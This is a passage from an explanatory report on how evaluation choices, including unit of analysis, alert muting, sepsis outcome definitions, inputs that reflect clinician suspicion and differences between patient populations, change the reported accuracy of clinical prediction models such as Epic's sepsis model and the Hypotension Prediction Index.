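PPV falls so far because most sepsis begins early, while the model keeps scoring patients throughout their stay. At Tufts, 72% of cases began within 12 hours of admission. A patient who stays four days without developing sepsis counts as one negative at the encounter level but nearly 100 in an hourly count, and any of those hourly scores can trigger a false alert.

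### Muting repeated alerts

To reduce the number of alerts, many hospitals mute them for a few hours after one fires for a patient. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the prediction-level AUROC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early, which silences later alerts that would have been more useful. If the patient in the table had scored 26 at hour 10, the resulting alert would have counted as false, because sepsis was still ten hours away. It would also have silenced the true alert at hour 16.

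The figure of 0.53 understates the model's value in one respect, because a nurse who examined the patient at hour 10 may still be watching her at hour 16, even if the software gives no alert. But the hospital would be relying on the nurse's memory during the hours when the warning matters most.

Muting does reduce the number of alarms. Lichtner (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, tested a sepsis model trained on US data in the intensive care units of the Charité, a university hospital in Berlin. At a sensitivity of 80%, patients without sepsis each set off 0.55 alarms an hour, or about 13 a day. Muting for four hours after each alarm cut this to 0.14 an hour, or about three a day. Alarms for patients with sepsis fell in almost the same proportion, from 0.74 to 0.18 an hour, so the remaining alarms were no more likely to be correct.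 Wong and colleagues also found that eight-hour muting at their four health systems greatly reduced the number of alerts, but PPV remained low.

### Why the highest score usually favours the model

Tuttle and colleagues object to the encounter-level method mainly because the analyst chooses the score knowing when sepsis began, which nobody at the bedside knows. For the patient in the table, the analyst would look only at the eight hours before onset and so would not count her false alerts at hours 2 and 4. A patient without sepsis has no onset, so the analyst searches the whole stay. Sensitivity then describes an eight-hour window and specificity describes a stay of any length. Each makes sense on its own, but Tuttle and colleagues argue that an AUROC built from both does not correspond to any decision a clinician makes.

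Patients who stay longer are more likely to have a false alert because each new score is another chance of one. If every hourly score had an independent 2% chance of crossing the threshold by accident, the chance of at least one false alert in n hours would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 10% after five hours and 62% after 48. The real increase is slower because successive scores for the same patient tend to be similar, but longer stays still produce higher maximum scores. At Tufts, the median stay without sepsis was only 4.7 hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alert.

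The same effect can make an encounter-level figure too low as well as too high, depending on how long the two groups of patients were observed. In Berlin, patients without sepsis tended to be observed for longer than the others took to develop it. Lichtner corrected for this by pairing each patient without sepsis with a random sepsis patient and ignoring all scores after the time that sepsis patient's sepsis began. The AUROC based on the highest score rose by 0.08, while the prediction-level AUROC of 0.67 barely changed.

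The AUROC also depends on how late in the stay the analyst looks for the patient's highest score. Kamran and colleagues tested version 1 of Epic's model on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 when they used all scores up to discharge, but 0.62 when they stopped once the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A vendor that includes later scores is partly measuring how well its model recognises sepsis that has already begun.

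Prediction-level evaluation also has weaknesses, and Tuttle and colleagues recommend using it alongside the encounter-level method rather than instead of it. They point out that its results depend on the analyst's choice of time window and horizon and are harder to interpret clinically. With an eight-hour horizon, for example, an alert nine hours before sepsis counts as false, though a nurse might find it useful. Patients with long stays also contribute far more predictions than others and can dominate the result. Lichtner dealt with this by giving less weight to each score from a patient who had many.

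### Three horizons at four health systems

Wong and colleagues applied both methods to version 2 at four health systems, all of which had localised the model. The table shows the AUROC by encounter and by prediction at three horizons. The lower rows show how many alerts staff would have to check to find one true alert, at the threshold that catches 60% of cases when counted by encounter.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
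|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, next 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| AUROC, next 12 hours | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, whole stay | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Alerts per true one, next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Alerts per true one, next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Alerts per true one, whole stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

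As the horizon grows, the AUROC falls and the share of correct alerts (the PPV) rises. The model ranks patients best when sepsis is close, because the signs are strongest then. But an alert is more likely to prove correct if sepsis has several days to appear. A vendor could accurately quote the AUROC for four hours and the PPV for the whole stay, but no single use of the model would achieve both.

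Version 1 shows the same contrast. At Michigan, about one in eight flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. But according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, staff who responded every time a score crossed the threshold would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one case of sepsis occurring within the next four hours.

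At the four systems, AUROC was 0.03 to 0.07 lower per prediction than per encounter at a four-hour horizon, and 0.04 to 0.07 lower at 12 hours. At Tufts, with an eight-hour horizon, it was 0.24 lower. The four systems used localised versions of the model, and Tufts did not. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) also found a small gap with a localised version. At nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the same region as Tufts, the AUROC was 0.89 per encounter and 0.84 per prediction at eight hours. But the encounter-level AUROC at Tufts, 0.86, is well within the range of the localised models, so localisation could explain the larger drop only if it improved the prediction-level figure a great deal and the encounter-level figure hardly at all.

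The averaging method may explain more. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay. Wong and colleagues seem to have pooled all predictions, so a score from one patient's third hour can be compared with a score from another's third day. Both sepsis and high scores are most common soon after arrival. At Tufts, 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with less than 3% later. Pooling therefore raises a model's measured performance if it gives higher scores to new arrivals, even if it cannot tell which of them will develop sepsis. Measuring how much of the gap this explains would require applying both methods to the same records.

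The studies agree much more closely on the proportion of alerts that are false. The prediction-level PPV was about 4% at Tufts and between 2% and 5% at the four systems for horizons of 4 and 12 hours. A hospital that plans to respond to every alert can expect most of them to be false, whichever AUROC is closer to the truth.

According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic's internal validation of version 2 gave an encounter-level AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. If a hospital compares a prediction-level AUROC with that range, the model may appear to fall short only because the hospital counted differently. The prediction-level method is still useful for seeing where in the hospital a model works, because each prediction belongs to one place while a patient may pass through several. With this method, Dutta and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive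 care.

### Patients left out of the count

Excluding patients can also change a performance figure. Wong and colleagues excluded some patients when they followed Epic's advice on first-hour scores without a blood count, so the 60% sensitivity at each system applies only to the sepsis cases that remained. The last row of the table shows what the sensitivity would be if the excluded cases counted as missed, which is 60% multiplied by the share of cases that remained.

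| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases left out | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity, remaining cases | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity, all cases | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Leaving these patients out is defensible, because no model can give advance warning of sepsis that is present almost on arrival, and emergency staff may well have recognised it already. The 60% figure is reasonable for judging the model's accuracy. But a hospital that wants to know how much of its sepsis the alert will catch in time needs the lower figure, which at Michigan is well under half.

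Excluding even a small share of hospitalisations can change a model's measured sensitivity. Tuttle and colleagues left out 119 hospitalisations because the first score came at the moment sepsis began. These were less than 0.4% of all hospitalisations but about 10% of the sepsis cases. If they were counted as missed, sensitivity at Tufts would fall from 62% to 56%.

### The dispute over the Hypotension Prediction Index

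Some researchers test a model only at fixed times before the outcome, such as six hours before sepsis begins. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 studies of sepsis models in *A methodological systematic review of validation and performance*. The median AUROC was 0.886 six hours before onset, but 0.783 when researchers tested models at outside hospitals using all time points. Part of that drop comes from the change of hospital.

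A test at fixed times needs comparison readings from patients who did not have the outcome, and the choice of those readings is the main issue in a dispute over the Hypotension Prediction Index. This software from the US company Edwards Lifesciences is used during surgery and in intensive care. It analyses the pressure wave in a patient's artery and warns that mean arterial pressure is about to fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* reports that the AUROC in the original study was 0.97 five minutes before the event and 0.95 at ten and fifteen minutes. The developers counted pressures below 65 as hypotension and pressures above 75 as normal, and left out everything in between.

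Critics argue that this made the test too easy. During an operation, a patient whose pressure is 71 may soon drop below 65 or stay near 71 for an hour. But in the original data, the readings that counted as normal were all above 75, so a reading of 71 was a nearly certain sign of approaching hypotension. An alarm set at 75 would rarely have been wrong in that test, but in an operating theatre it might sound for long periods without hypotension following.

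Pressures in the omitted range can be common in ordinary practice. *Towards reliable prediction of intraoperative hypotension*, which studied other prediction methods, found that 49% of the periods without hypotension in a dataset from Karolinska in Sweden had pressures between 65 and 75. The share was 18% to 20% in two other datasets.

*AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* extends the criticism to the model's training. It argues that the developers used the outcome to select the training data, and that the model therefore learned to rely mostly on the patient's current pressure. In a study of 100 surgical patients, the correlation between the index and current pressure was 0.99. If the two are that close, an ordinary blood pressure alarm set somewhat above 65 might work about as well.

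In *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index* (2024), Davies, Jian and colleagues, a team of ten that includes four employees of the maker, Edwards, acknowledge that the original validation excluded a "grey zone". They state that an analysis should reflect how clinicians use the data in practice, and they reanalysed data from nine earlier studies on that basis.

Later tests, separate from that reanalysis, give the index some support. *Performance of a machine-learning algorithm to predict hypotension in mechanically ventilated patients* reports on 41 intensive care patients with Covid-19. The researchers looked at the 20 minutes after each alert, regardless of blood pressure at the time, and measured an AUROC of 0.95. At the best threshold, 69% of alerts were correct, with a median warning of about four minutes. But these patients had a median of 21 episodes of hypotension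 each, and PPV would be lower in patients with fewer. *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension* reports an AUROC of 0.94 in 282 patients breathing without a ventilator.

Other results are weaker. A meta-analysis cited in *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* found a pooled AUROC of 0.89, below the original figures. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* reports moderate to low accuracy in a study of 20 liver transplant patients. It also describes a pilot trial of 214 surgical patients in which the index did not reduce hypotension, possibly because anaesthetists often did not act on the alerts. Other randomised trials found a reduction, as Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) note in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative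 hypotension*.

The Covid-19 study included pressures in the grey zone, so the objection about leaving them out does not apply to it. But a plain pressure alarm might also have scored well in the same patients, so the study does not answer the objection that the index mirrors current pressure. A buyer would need to see a comparison of the index and the alarm on the same patients, like the one Rellum and colleagues made.

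### Questions for the vendor

A hospital that receives a declared figure can ask the vendor how it was counted:

- Does the AUROC count patients, hospital visits or single predictions? If the vendor has only one of these figures, can it calculate the others?
- If each visit has one score, which score is it? Over what period did the analyst look for it in patients with the outcome, and over what period in those without?
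- If every prediction counts, what is the horizon? Did the analyst pool all predictions or compare patients at the same hour of their stay?
- How many false alerts should staff expect for each true one, at the threshold and with the muting rule that this hospital plans to use?
- How many patients with the outcome had no usable score beforehand, and did the vendor leave them out or count them as missed?
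- Did the test leave out patients or readings that were hard to classify, and what is the figure with them included?

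## How the outcome is defined and whether clinicians already suspect it

Two hospitals that use the same unit of analysis can still get different AUROCs from the same model, because they may disagree about which patients had sepsis. No single laboratory test establishes sepsis, so an outcome definition has to rely on signs in the records, such as a culture order, a course of antibiotics or a failing kidney. The definition also sets an onset time, and only scores from before that time count as predictions. A vendor and a hospital may use different definitions without either being wrong.

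### Four rules and when each starts the clock

Studies of US sepsis models mostly use one of four kinds of rule.

| Rule | Main purpose | What the records must show | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing codes | Payment | A sepsis diagnosis code for the stay | The code has no time of onset, so the analyst has to choose one |
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | Suspected infection and new organ dysfunction | Differs between studies |
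| SEP-1 | Quality reporting by US hospitals | At least two signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse, and organ dysfunction | When both conditions hold |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | A culture, sustained antibiotics and organ dysfunction | At the first of these, or when all are present |

Sepsis-3 is the third international consensus definition of sepsis. In the version that Wong and colleagues used, an infection counts as suspected if staff order a culture of blood or another body fluid and the patient receives at least two doses of antibiotics. The first dose must fall between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it. The definition also requires organ dysfunction, meaning a rise of at least two points on the SOFA scale, which grades how badly the organs are failing. The rise must occur between 48 hours before the suspected infection and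 24 hours after it.

SEP-1 comes from Medicare's quality programme, and the Adult Sepsis Event comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to Dutta and colleagues, comparisons with chart review show that Sepsis-3's infection criteria catch more true infections than the Adult Sepsis Event's, but also produce more false positives.

The choice of rule can decide whether an alert was early or late. Suppose a patient's record contains these events:

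| Hours after arrival | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 | A blood test shows new kidney failure |
| 4 | The model's score crosses the threshold |
| 5 | A doctor orders a blood culture |
| 6 | A nurse gives the first dose of antibiotics |
| 7 | The patient has a fever and a fast pulse |

Dutta and colleagues set the onset of an Adult Sepsis Event at the earliest qualifying event, which for this patient is the kidney failure at hour 2. The alert comes at hour 4, two hours too late, so the model has missed this patient. For Sepsis-3, they set onset at the culture or the antibiotics, whichever came first, so the same alert gives an hour's warning. Under SEP-1, onset is at hour 7 and the alert gives three hours' warning.

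Studies that use Sepsis-3 differ in which event they count as onset. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* dates onset from the rise in the SOFA score, which for this patient is hour 2. Wong and colleagues used the first time the patient met the criteria, which would be hour 6. Lichtner had no culture data from the Berlin hospital and instead treated three days of antibiotics as a sign of suspected infection.

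How the outcome is defined can affect a result as much as the choice of model does. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* compares three ways of defining sepsis onset under Sepsis-3, using one US intensive care database. The number of admissions with sepsis ranged from 867 to 2,178, depending on the definition. Changing the definition moved the AUROC by up to 6%, while the best type of model gained between 1% and 5% under any one definition.

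Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event also depend on what staff do, because both require cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treats does not count as a case, a limitation that Wong and colleagues acknowledge. If the model flags such a patient and staff ignore the alert, the alert counts as a false alarm. A hospital where doctors order cultures more readily will also record more sepsis, even if its patients are no sicker.

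### One model under three rules

Dutta and colleagues directly measured the effect of the outcome definition at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals. They trained version 2 of Epic's model locally on about 250,000 encounters, using Sepsis-3 as the outcome. They then ran it in silent mode from March to August 2024, collected scores for 198,494 new encounters, and compared the same scores with three outcome definitions.

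| | SEP-1 | Sepsis-3 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 2,366 (1.2%) | 5,832 (2.9%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 5.8 hours | 4.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 6.8% | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Median warning at that threshold | 4.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours |

The model had its highest AUROC under SEP-1, although it was trained using the Sepsis-3 definition. The timing of onset is a likely reason. The AUROC was higher under definitions that place onset later, when the model has more data and the illness has had more time to show. SEP-1 may also select sicker patients, who are easier to tell apart from the rest. In-hospital mortality was 21.9% among patients who met the SEP-1 definition and 18.7% among those who met the Adult Sepsis Event definition.

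The share of correct alerts was highest under Sepsis-3. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises this share across thresholds. Precision is PPV and recall is sensitivity, so the AUPRC is roughly the average PPV as the threshold falls and the model catches more cases. Unlike the AUROC, the AUPRC depends on the outcome rate, and Sepsis-3 counted about two and a half times as many cases as SEP-1.

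The PPV formula shows how much this matters. At the balanced threshold for Sepsis-3, the model had a sensitivity of 82.4% and wrongly flagged 19.3% of encounters without sepsis. With the same two rates and SEP-1's outcome rate of 1.2%, PPV would be:

(0.824 × 0.012) ÷ [(0.824 × 0.012) + (0.193 × 0.988)] = 4.9%

The measured PPV under SEP-1 was 6.8%, so better ranking made up only some of the difference. A model that scores patients at random has an AUPRC about equal to the outcome rate. The model's AUPRC was about 13 times that baseline under SEP-1, 8 times under Sepsis-3 and 6 times under the Adult Sepsis Event.

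Some alerts therefore appear false only because of the definition of sepsis used. At least 3,466 encounters counted as sepsis under Sepsis-3 but not under SEP-1. An alert during one of these encounters would be correct under Sepsis-3 but false under SEP-1.

### How much of the Michigan gap the definition explains

Karandeep Singh attributed the gap between Epic's declared figure for version 1 and the Michigan result to different definitions, not to a mistake by Epic. According to University of Michigan IHPI, Epic counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated onset from when the clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh objected that billing practice differs between hospitals and that clinicians miss some sepsis. The Michigan team counted patients who met the CDC's criteria and patients whose diagnosis codes were supported by signs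 of inflammation and organ dysfunction, according to *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

The gap in AUROC is between 0.13 and 0.20. At Mass General Brigham, changing the rule for defining sepsis moved the AUROC by up to 0.09. A shift of that size would account for roughly half to two thirds of the gap, but it was measured on a different model, and none of the three rules there used billing codes. Dutta and colleagues also cite a study by Cull and others that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and measured an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, at the top of Epic's range.

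Differences between hospitals could also produce a gap this large. When Wong and colleagues applied the same definition at four health systems, version 1's AUROC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The definition probably explains a substantial part of the Michigan gap, but it may not explain all of it. Testing this directly would require applying Epic's original rule to the same Michigan hospitalisations.

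### Inputs that record a clinician's suspicion

A model can also have a high AUROC because it detects that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Of the 1,000 patients on the fictitious vendor's sheet, 70 develop sepsis. Suppose doctors order blood cultures for 60 of those 70 and for 140 of the other 930. A program that gives a score of 1 to every patient with a culture order and 0 to everyone else has a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 85%. When a score has only two values, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which here is 0.85. That is higher than the 0.83 on the vendor's sheet, but the program gives doctors no new information.

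Real models combine such inputs with vital signs and test results, so the effect is harder to see. Version 1 of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input. In Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions*, Singh explains that the model's score rises after a clinician recognises sepsis and prescribes antibiotics. He suspects this is one reason researchers in Cleveland found that the model missed only 10% of sepsis patients, while his own team found that it missed two thirds. He thinks the Cleveland researchers had included scores from after the onset of sepsis.

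Leaving orders and drugs out of the inputs does not fully remove the problem. Lichtner's model also received a marker for each input showing whether its value was missing, and these markers indicate which patients staff chose to test.

Kamran and colleagues tested how much version 1 depended on clinicians' suspicion. At Michigan, they looked for orders that suggest a doctor is considering sepsis: lactate tests, blood cultures, antibiotics and intravenous fluids. In 84.8% of the 3,766 hospitalisations with sepsis, at least one such order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The first of these orders was a lactate test in 47% of cases, antibiotics in 24% and a blood culture in 20%.

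They then recalculated the model's performance from scores up to successively earlier points. PPV is for the hospital's threshold of 6.

| Scores included | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% |
| Before an order for fluids | 0.61 | 8% |
| Before an order for a blood culture | 0.53 | 6% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% |

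The model flagged 79% of the sepsis cases over the whole stay, 38% before the patients met the criteria, and only 20% before the first order. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, says the team suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

Part of the fall occurs because the record contains less information of every kind early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 orders when the first sign of treatment appeared, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the criteria to 0.51 for those made before treatment, a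 drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. If the missing data lowered both AUROCs equally, about 0.06 of the drop for Epic's model came from its reliance on what clinicians had done. This estimate is rough because missing data may not affect the two models equally.

The AUROC of 0.47 is based on each patient's highest score, and patients without sepsis had more time to reach a high one. Their median stay was 86 hours, while patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours. The result therefore does not mean that a high score indicated good health. Lichtner's correction for unequal observation times raised the AUROC by 0.04 on US data and by 0.08 in Berlin. An increase of similar size at Michigan would bring 0.47 to between 0.51 and 0.55, which is still close to chance.

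These results also make Epic's declared figure harder to explain by its definition of onset alone. Epic dated onset from the clinician's intervention. If it discarded all later scores, its test resembled those in the lower rows of the table and should have produced a lower AUROC than the Michigan study. The choice of billed cases, differences between hospitals, or scores that followed an earlier order would then have to offset that expected reduction as well as explain why Epic's figure was higher.

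Other studies of version 1 found that its alerts came late. In a five-hospital study reported by EHRIntelligence, clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the higher, more accurate thresholds of 8 to 10. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found a median warning time of zero minutes at a threshold of 6 in two county emergency departments. The alert appeared at some point in 41% of the encounters with sepsis, but sensitivity within a six-hour window was 14.7%.

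### The second version before clinicians act

Version 2 has lost much less accuracy in tests of this kind. Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis with the reference time set to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if one came before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Lead time is the time from the first score above the threshold to the reference time.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
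|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before Sepsis-3 criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median lead time to Sepsis-3 criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Median lead time to the first order | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, so version 2 does not appear to depend heavily on those orders. However, clinicians at all four systems saw the alerts, so in some cases the alert may have come before the clinician's order only because it prompted that order.

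The lead times describe only the sepsis cases that the model caught, which were 60% of those in the analysis. In Oregon, the middle half of lead times to the Sepsis-3 criteria ranged from 1.3 to 81.4 hours. A score that crosses the threshold three days before sepsis may have reflected some other illness, and a doctor who examined the patient then might have found no infection to treat. The middle half of lead times to the first order began at zero, so about a quarter of the Oregon patients whom the model caught got essentially no warning before a clinician acted.

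A model may also flag sepsis before the patient meets the Sepsis-3 criteria and still be too late to change treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read vignettes based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. At Emory and MetroHealth, the model's median lead over those criteria was shorter. The survey only suggests that the model is too late, because clinicians may act sooner on a vignette than they would on a busy ward.

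At Mass General Brigham, where clinicians did not see the scores, Dutta and colleagues also excluded scores recorded after a treatment or test order. When they used only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, neither the AUROC nor the AUPRC fell under Sepsis-3 or the Adult Sepsis Event definition, but the AUROC fell slightly under SEP-1.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The study's Sepsis-3 definition already set onset at the order for a culture or antibiotics, so patients with sepsis had few later scores to remove. The Adult Sepsis Event definition set onset at least as early. SEP-1 was the only one of the three definitions whose onset time did not depend on those orders, and the only one under which the AUROC fell.

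A lactate order does not set the Sepsis-3 onset time, so removing the scores that followed one was a more demanding test. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, the largest loss reported for version 2 in either study. This drop is hard to reconcile with Dutta and colleagues' conclusion that performance before clinical recognition did not degrade significantly, especially since a lactate order was the most common first sign of suspicion at Michigan.

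The AUPRC rose at the same time, from 0.24 to 0.38. If the model had only lost information, both measures would probably have fallen. The rise suggests that the comparison also shifted towards a group in which sepsis was more common. Such patients tend to be sicker and harder to rank, which would lower the AUROC even if the model did not depend on lactate orders. An analyst could separate the two explanations by comparing the AUROC for the same patients' scores before and after the lactate order.

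When Wong and colleagues used the lactate order as the starting point at their four systems, the AUROC fell by only 0.00 to 0.02. The Mass General Brigham result may therefore reflect local testing habits or the way the researchers selected scores, rather than a general weakness of version 2. A hospital can find out which result applies to it by repeating the lactate analysis on its own records.

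### Whether confirming a suspicion is useful

A vendor could object that these tests are too strict. Doctors often suspect sepsis without being sure, and a high score might lead them to give antibiotics now instead of waiting for another result. An alert could also reach a nurse or pharmacist who does not know what the doctor suspects.

An order is an imperfect sign that clinicians suspect sepsis. At Michigan, 38% of the lactate orders for patients with sepsis came from an order set, and an alert that follows such an order could still be the first warning. Discarding every score after the first order therefore understates what the model can contribute.

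There is also some evidence that patients can benefit. MetroHealth reports a study in its emergency department where some clinicians saw the alerts and others gave usual care. Patients whose clinicians saw the alerts received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. Wong and colleagues cite it as a randomised trial of a warning system for both clinicians and pharmacists. Version 2 did not yet exist, so the study used the same first version that performed so poorly at Michigan before patients were treated. The result supports the combination of alert, pharmacist and response, but does not show how much the score's accuracy contributed.

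*Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis*, a conference abstract, reports on a customised alert in Epic's record system among 7,084 emergency patients with suspected sepsis. The alert fired before the first antibiotic order in 78% of cases but did not shorten the time to that order.

Cull and others reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after their hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model. Dutta and colleagues warn that this before-and-after comparison is open to bias. The study identified sepsis by billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis may find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment is no better.

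The objection does not justify relying on the AUROC of 0.87 for the whole stay, because that figure does not measure how well a score confirms a suspicion. Most of the patients without sepsis in that calculation were probably never suspected of having it, and ranking them below the sepsis patients is easy. A doctor who has already ordered a culture needs to know which of the patients with cultures have sepsis. In the example of 1,000 patients, 200 have culture orders, and 60 of those develop sepsis. The program that merely copies the order has an AUROC of 0.85 across the hospital but 0.5 among those 200 patients, because it gives them all the same score.

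A hospital that wants a model for this purpose should therefore test it on patients whom clinicians already suspect of having the condition, using scores from after the first order but before the decision to treat. If it wants early warning instead, it should use only scores from before that order. In both cases, the hospital should first use the vendor's outcome definition, so it can compare its result with the vendor's performance figure, and then repeat the test with the definition that matches the care it wants to improve.

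## Differences between patient populations

Even when a hospital uses the vendor's unit of analysis and outcome definition, its patients differ from the vendor's, which can change the performance figure in three ways. The outcome may be rarer or more common. The patients may be more alike, which makes them harder to rank by risk. The most serious case is concept shift, where patients with the same record have a different risk at the new hospital than in the vendor's data.

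### The outcome rate

The fictitious vendor's sheet gave a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 85% and an outcome rate of 7%. Suppose a smaller hospital buys the model and the sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but only 2% of its patients develop sepsis. Of 1,000 patients, 20 develop sepsis and the model flags 16 of them. It also wrongly flags 15% of the other 980, or 147 patients. The PPV is 16 out of 163, or about 10%, compared with 29% on the vendor's sheet. Staff answer 163 alerts instead of 196, but they find only 16 cases instead of 56.

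The arithmetic is simpler in odds:

odds of sepsis after an alert = odds before the alert × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

With the vendor's numbers, an alert multiplies the odds by 0.80 ÷ 0.15, or 5.3, at every hospital. The starting odds decide the rest.

| Outcome rate | PPV | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18.6 |
| 2% | 10% | 9.2 |
| 4% | 18% | 4.5 |
| 7% | 29% | 2.5 |
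| 10% | 37% | 1.7 |

Dutta and colleagues found a similar effect in real data from nine Mass General Brigham hospitals. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.88 at the academic centres, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. The sepsis rates were 3.9%, 2.3% and 0.9%, respectively. The AUPRC, roughly the average PPV across thresholds, was 0.25 at the academic centres and 0.23 at the community hospitals, but only 0.12 at the critical access hospitals. The model ranked patients about equally well at the critical access hospitals and the academic centres, but nurses at the critical access hospitals would see far more false alerts for each true one.

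### Whether sensitivity and specificity stay fixed

The calculation above assumes that sensitivity and specificity do not depend on how common a disease is. Clinicians often learn this as a rule, but it holds only if the patients with the outcome are similar at both hospitals, and so are the patients without it. Sensitivity is calculated only from the first group and specificity only from the second, so a change in the groups' sizes alone affects neither figure. However, the patients within each group often differ between hospitals too, which can change both figures.

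*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) argues that whether a model's performance measures carry over to a different patient population depends partly on whether the predictors cause the outcome or the outcome causes the predictors. In diagnosis, the disease is already present and causes the signs, as when a heart attack causes chest pain and an abnormal heart tracing. A cardiac centre sees more heart attacks than a general practice, but if a heart attack looks the same in both, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC carry over. Calibration does not carry over, because a patient with given signs is more likely to be having a heart attack at the cardiac centre.

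In prognosis, the patient's characteristics help to cause a later outcome, as age and cholesterol do for future heart attacks. A new clinic may have older patients, but a well-calibrated model stays well calibrated if people with the same characteristics have the same risk there as where the model was developed. However, its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC change with the mix of patients.

van Amsterdam illustrates the argument with simulated patients in three settings. The AUROCs in the table follow mathematically from the simulation's settings, for a model whose predictions are as good as the data allow.

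| | Screening | General practice | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: share with the disease | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Diagnosis: AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Prognosis: average risk | 9% | 33% | 33% |
| Prognosis: AUROC | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The diagnostic model's AUROC is the same in every setting, but a model developed in screening would understate the risk in hospital, where a patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have a 50% chance of having the disease. The prognostic model remains calibrated, but its AUROC drops from 0.65 in general practice to 0.61 in hospital because the hospital patients' risks are closer together. The average risk is the same in both groups, so the outcome rate cannot explain the drop.

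Van Amsterdam tested this idea on real models, using a published review of cardiovascular models. As predicted, AUROC varied more between the original study and later ones for prognostic models than for diagnostic models. However, the comparison is lopsided because only 16 of the 1,170 usable validations were of diagnostic models.

Age and cancer raise the risk of sepsis, while fever and low blood pressure result from it. Epic's model uses both kinds of information, so it belongs partly to each class. van Amsterdam advises developers to use only one kind where they can, because a model that mixes them loses both guarantees. Even a purely diagnostic model keeps its sensitivity and specificity only if the disease looks the same in both places. The deep vein thrombosis model described earlier was diagnostic, but its sensitivity and specificity were both lower in general practice, so the patients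 there must have differed in more than how common clots were.

If a vendor reports the same AUROC and the same calibration at several hospitals, those hospitals probably had very similar patients, and the results give a buyer little idea of how the model would perform at a hospital with different patients. A model that kept one of the two measures steady while the other changed has passed a harder test, because the patients probably varied more between hospitals.

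### Patients who resemble one another

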